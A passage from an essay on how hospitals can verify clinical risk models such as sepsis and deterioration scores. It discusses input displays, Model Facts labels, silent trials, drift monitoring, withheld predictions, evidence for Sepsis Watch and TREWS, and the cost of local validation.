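| Monitoring | Finds new faults | No | No | Yes, over time |
| Withheld predictions | Can flag unusual data | No | No | In part |
| Promises with named verifiers | No | No | States the intended patients | Yes, if someone checks |

Only a readable model restores the calculation check for a clinician.

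**The screen should show each input with the time it was recorded.** In the NEWS2 example, the doctor needed to see "breathing rate 18" with that morning's time beside it. Nobody will read 66 rows for a boosted-tree sepsis score, so missing, substituted and old values should come first. Diagnoses should appear too, because a GP who saw "no" beside a disease she was treating could have spotted a missing QRISK2 code immediately. The software already has these values, but the vendor has to design the display. AI-written text should have a dated link to its source.

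**Labels.** *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page "Model Facts" label, laid out like the information that comes with a medicine. The idea came from a meeting at Duke, a university health system in North Carolina. Duke had a model that predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, and planned to use the score to start conversations about goals of care. Someone at the meeting asked whether staff could also use it to choose patients for intensive care.

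The Duke team remembered the asthma case, in which some patients had low scores because intensive care had saved similar patients in the past. The team therefore wrote in its fact sheet, described in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, that staff should not use the score to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit treatment. A one-sentence warning on a label might prevent this misuse, which a performance test would not have done.

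The sample label for a sepsis model also gives the model's local accuracy, how it calculates the score, and a warning to staff not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis. The label is much shorter than the list of 31 items that American vendors had to disclose, but Sendak and colleagues had not tested whether clinicians read it or made better decisions with it. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewees said that people may ignore even essential information if it is hard to find or badly laid out. They wanted the information inside the software, along with training.

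In a **silent trial**, a hospital runs the model on current patients, hides the scores from staff and later compares them with what happened to the patients. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both tested Epic's sepsis score this way. Live data reveal faults that may not show up in a cleaned-up set of old records, such as vital signs that nurses enter two hours late. Hiding the scores also keeps alerts from changing the outcomes that analysts are measuring. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke tests its models on past patients and then on new ones before clinicians use them.

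A silent trial would have missed the asthma error, because doctors would have kept treating asthma patients as before. Such a trial also delays the benefits of a good model.

**Monitoring.** A model's accuracy can change after a hospital starts using it, because patients, laboratory methods and software change. But when alerts lead to effective treatment, accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose 100 patients are going to develop sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of those 60, the records will show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity will seem to have dropped from 60% to 50% because the prevented cases no longer count as correct alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes this problem as a serious obstacle to updating Duke's sepsis model. A model retrained on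 such records could learn that the warning signs are harmless, which would repeat the asthma error.

Monitoring the inputs avoids this difficulty. If the share of patients with no recorded lactate jumps from 40% to 90% overnight, an analyst can look for a broken connection to the laboratory without waiting to see who gets sepsis.

**Withheld predictions.** Software can withhold a score when a patient's data are unlike its training data or when the prediction is too uncertain. Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) illustrates this with PrISM, his prototype for screening patients referred to an online mental health service in Denmark. PrISM could pass a case to a clinician if its uncertainty was higher than in 95% of the validation cases. It would then withhold about 5% of scores in normal use, and a rise to 15% would suggest that the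 patients or the data had changed.

Withholding scores helps with errors that make a patient's data look unusual. It would not have helped the woman on the beta-blocker, whose pulse looked normal, or the asthma patients, because the model had plenty of data about them. The screen also has to show "not scored" clearly, because staff may take a blank for a low risk. Hospitals should count patients whose scores were withheld when they report accuracy, because leaving such patients out made Epic's second sepsis model look better at Michigan.

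**Promises with named verifiers.** Kelly's larger proposal is to treat trust as a kind of contract with three promises: the stated risks should match what happens to patients, the model should work about equally well for every group it is meant for, and it should flag cases where its predictions may be unreliable.

The AUROC can't be used to check the first promise, but the expected calibration error can. It is the average gap between predicted risk and the actual outcome rate across groups of patients with similar predictions. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for 200 patients, and 14 of them (7%) have the outcome. It predicts a 30% risk for another 100, and 36 of them (36%) have the outcome. The gaps are 3 and 6 percentage points, and the average, weighted by the number of patients, is 4 points. A fault that halved every score would show up in this measure but not in the AUROC.

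Under Kelly's plan, the vendor produces the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. If the results are materially worse than when the hospital adopted the model, the hospital investigates, has the model corrected or suspends it. This would fix the problem with QRISK2, which nobody was required to check even though anyone could have.

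The "contract" Kelly describes is a professional agreement that doesn't settle legal liability, and many of the measures have no accepted limit for deciding when a promise has been broken. A hospital that wants to enforce the promises should write its own limits into the purchase contract.

### Tools that clinicians used without seeing inside

Duke's Sepsis Watch is a deep learning model, so clinicians can't work through its calculation, but Duke gave them other reasons to use it. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that the hospital interviewed users, let them send comments through the application and invited them to help design the evaluation. A committee of managers, doctors and nurses monitored the programme.

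The model has also performed well elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, a much narrower range than for Epic's first sepsis score. False alarms were still common, with an average positive predictive value across all thresholds of 18% to 25%, or roughly three to five false alarms for each correct alert.

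The test took place at new hospitals, but it wasn't independent, because five of the researchers had also worked on the model's development, which Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) reported in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. The results concern accuracy and don't show that the alerts helped patients. Even so, few models have done as well at several sites, according to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis research.

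The evidence on patients is stronger for TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Clinicians who received an alert could confirm it after assessing the patient. Adams and coauthors studied its use at five hospitals, where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower (plausible range 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it prevented one death for about every 30 patients. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients the system had also flagged as high risk.

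But the study didn't randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Staff may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with typical symptoms, or on shifts with enough nurses, and those patients might have done better anyway. Because the study compared fast with slow responses to TREWS, it doesn't show how patients would have done without the system. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS.

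*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital, and concludes that adoption depended on how well people and software worked together. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* similarly gives much of the credit for TREWS's results to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. The article accepts that the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Both cases show that clinicians will use a score they can't recalculate, but use alone doesn't show that their trust is justified, because people also follow wrong advice.

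Randomised trials can answer the question that the TREWS study left open. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, describes one at a hospital in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though faster antibiotics don't always save lives. Only three of the review's 11 studies looked at what happened after hospitals introduced an alert. Such trials are feasible for other warning systems too. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reports one that randomised groups of patients during ordinary care.

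### Who pays for the checking

Vendors would bear most of the cost of readable models. Rudin accepts that these models take more computing, more medical expertise and better-trained analysts, and that a company can hardly charge per prediction for three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model. Vendors could also provide input times, missing-data warnings and most of a label once, for all their customers.

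Silent trials and monitoring are different because each hospital needs results for its own patients. Suppose a hospital uses five scores and checks each one twice a year, once on schedule and once after an update. If each check takes an analyst two weeks, the checks take 20 weeks a year. A system of ten hospitals that share the same software can divide much of that work, while a rural hospital may have no analyst.

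Small hospitals also have to wait longer to find out how well a model works. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals would each take about 11 months to collect the roughly 100 sepsis cases needed to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, and the vendor might have updated the model by then.

Buying a model that passed its tests elsewhere doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) describe trying to set up TREWScore, a score for septic shock in intensive care. They ran into differences in the patients, the available inputs and the definition of the outcome. Their team had laboratory specialists and researchers from a university hospital, and a small hospital would have to find that expertise elsewhere.

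It would be fairest for vendors to pay for local tests and for an independent body, perhaps a university or a regional group of hospitals, to run them. Small hospitals could pool their cases, although the combined result might hide a problem at one of them. Kelly's plan makes the hospital responsible for verification, which is reasonable for Duke but too much for a hospital without analysts.

Until such a hospital has that help, it has good reason to prefer NEWS2 to an opaque deterioration score. Its nurses can check the NEWS2 inputs and arithmetic themselves. Only one of the commercial scores tested at Yale, eCART, was more accurate overall than NEWS2, and without an analyst the hospital couldn't tell whether that advantage held for its own patients.
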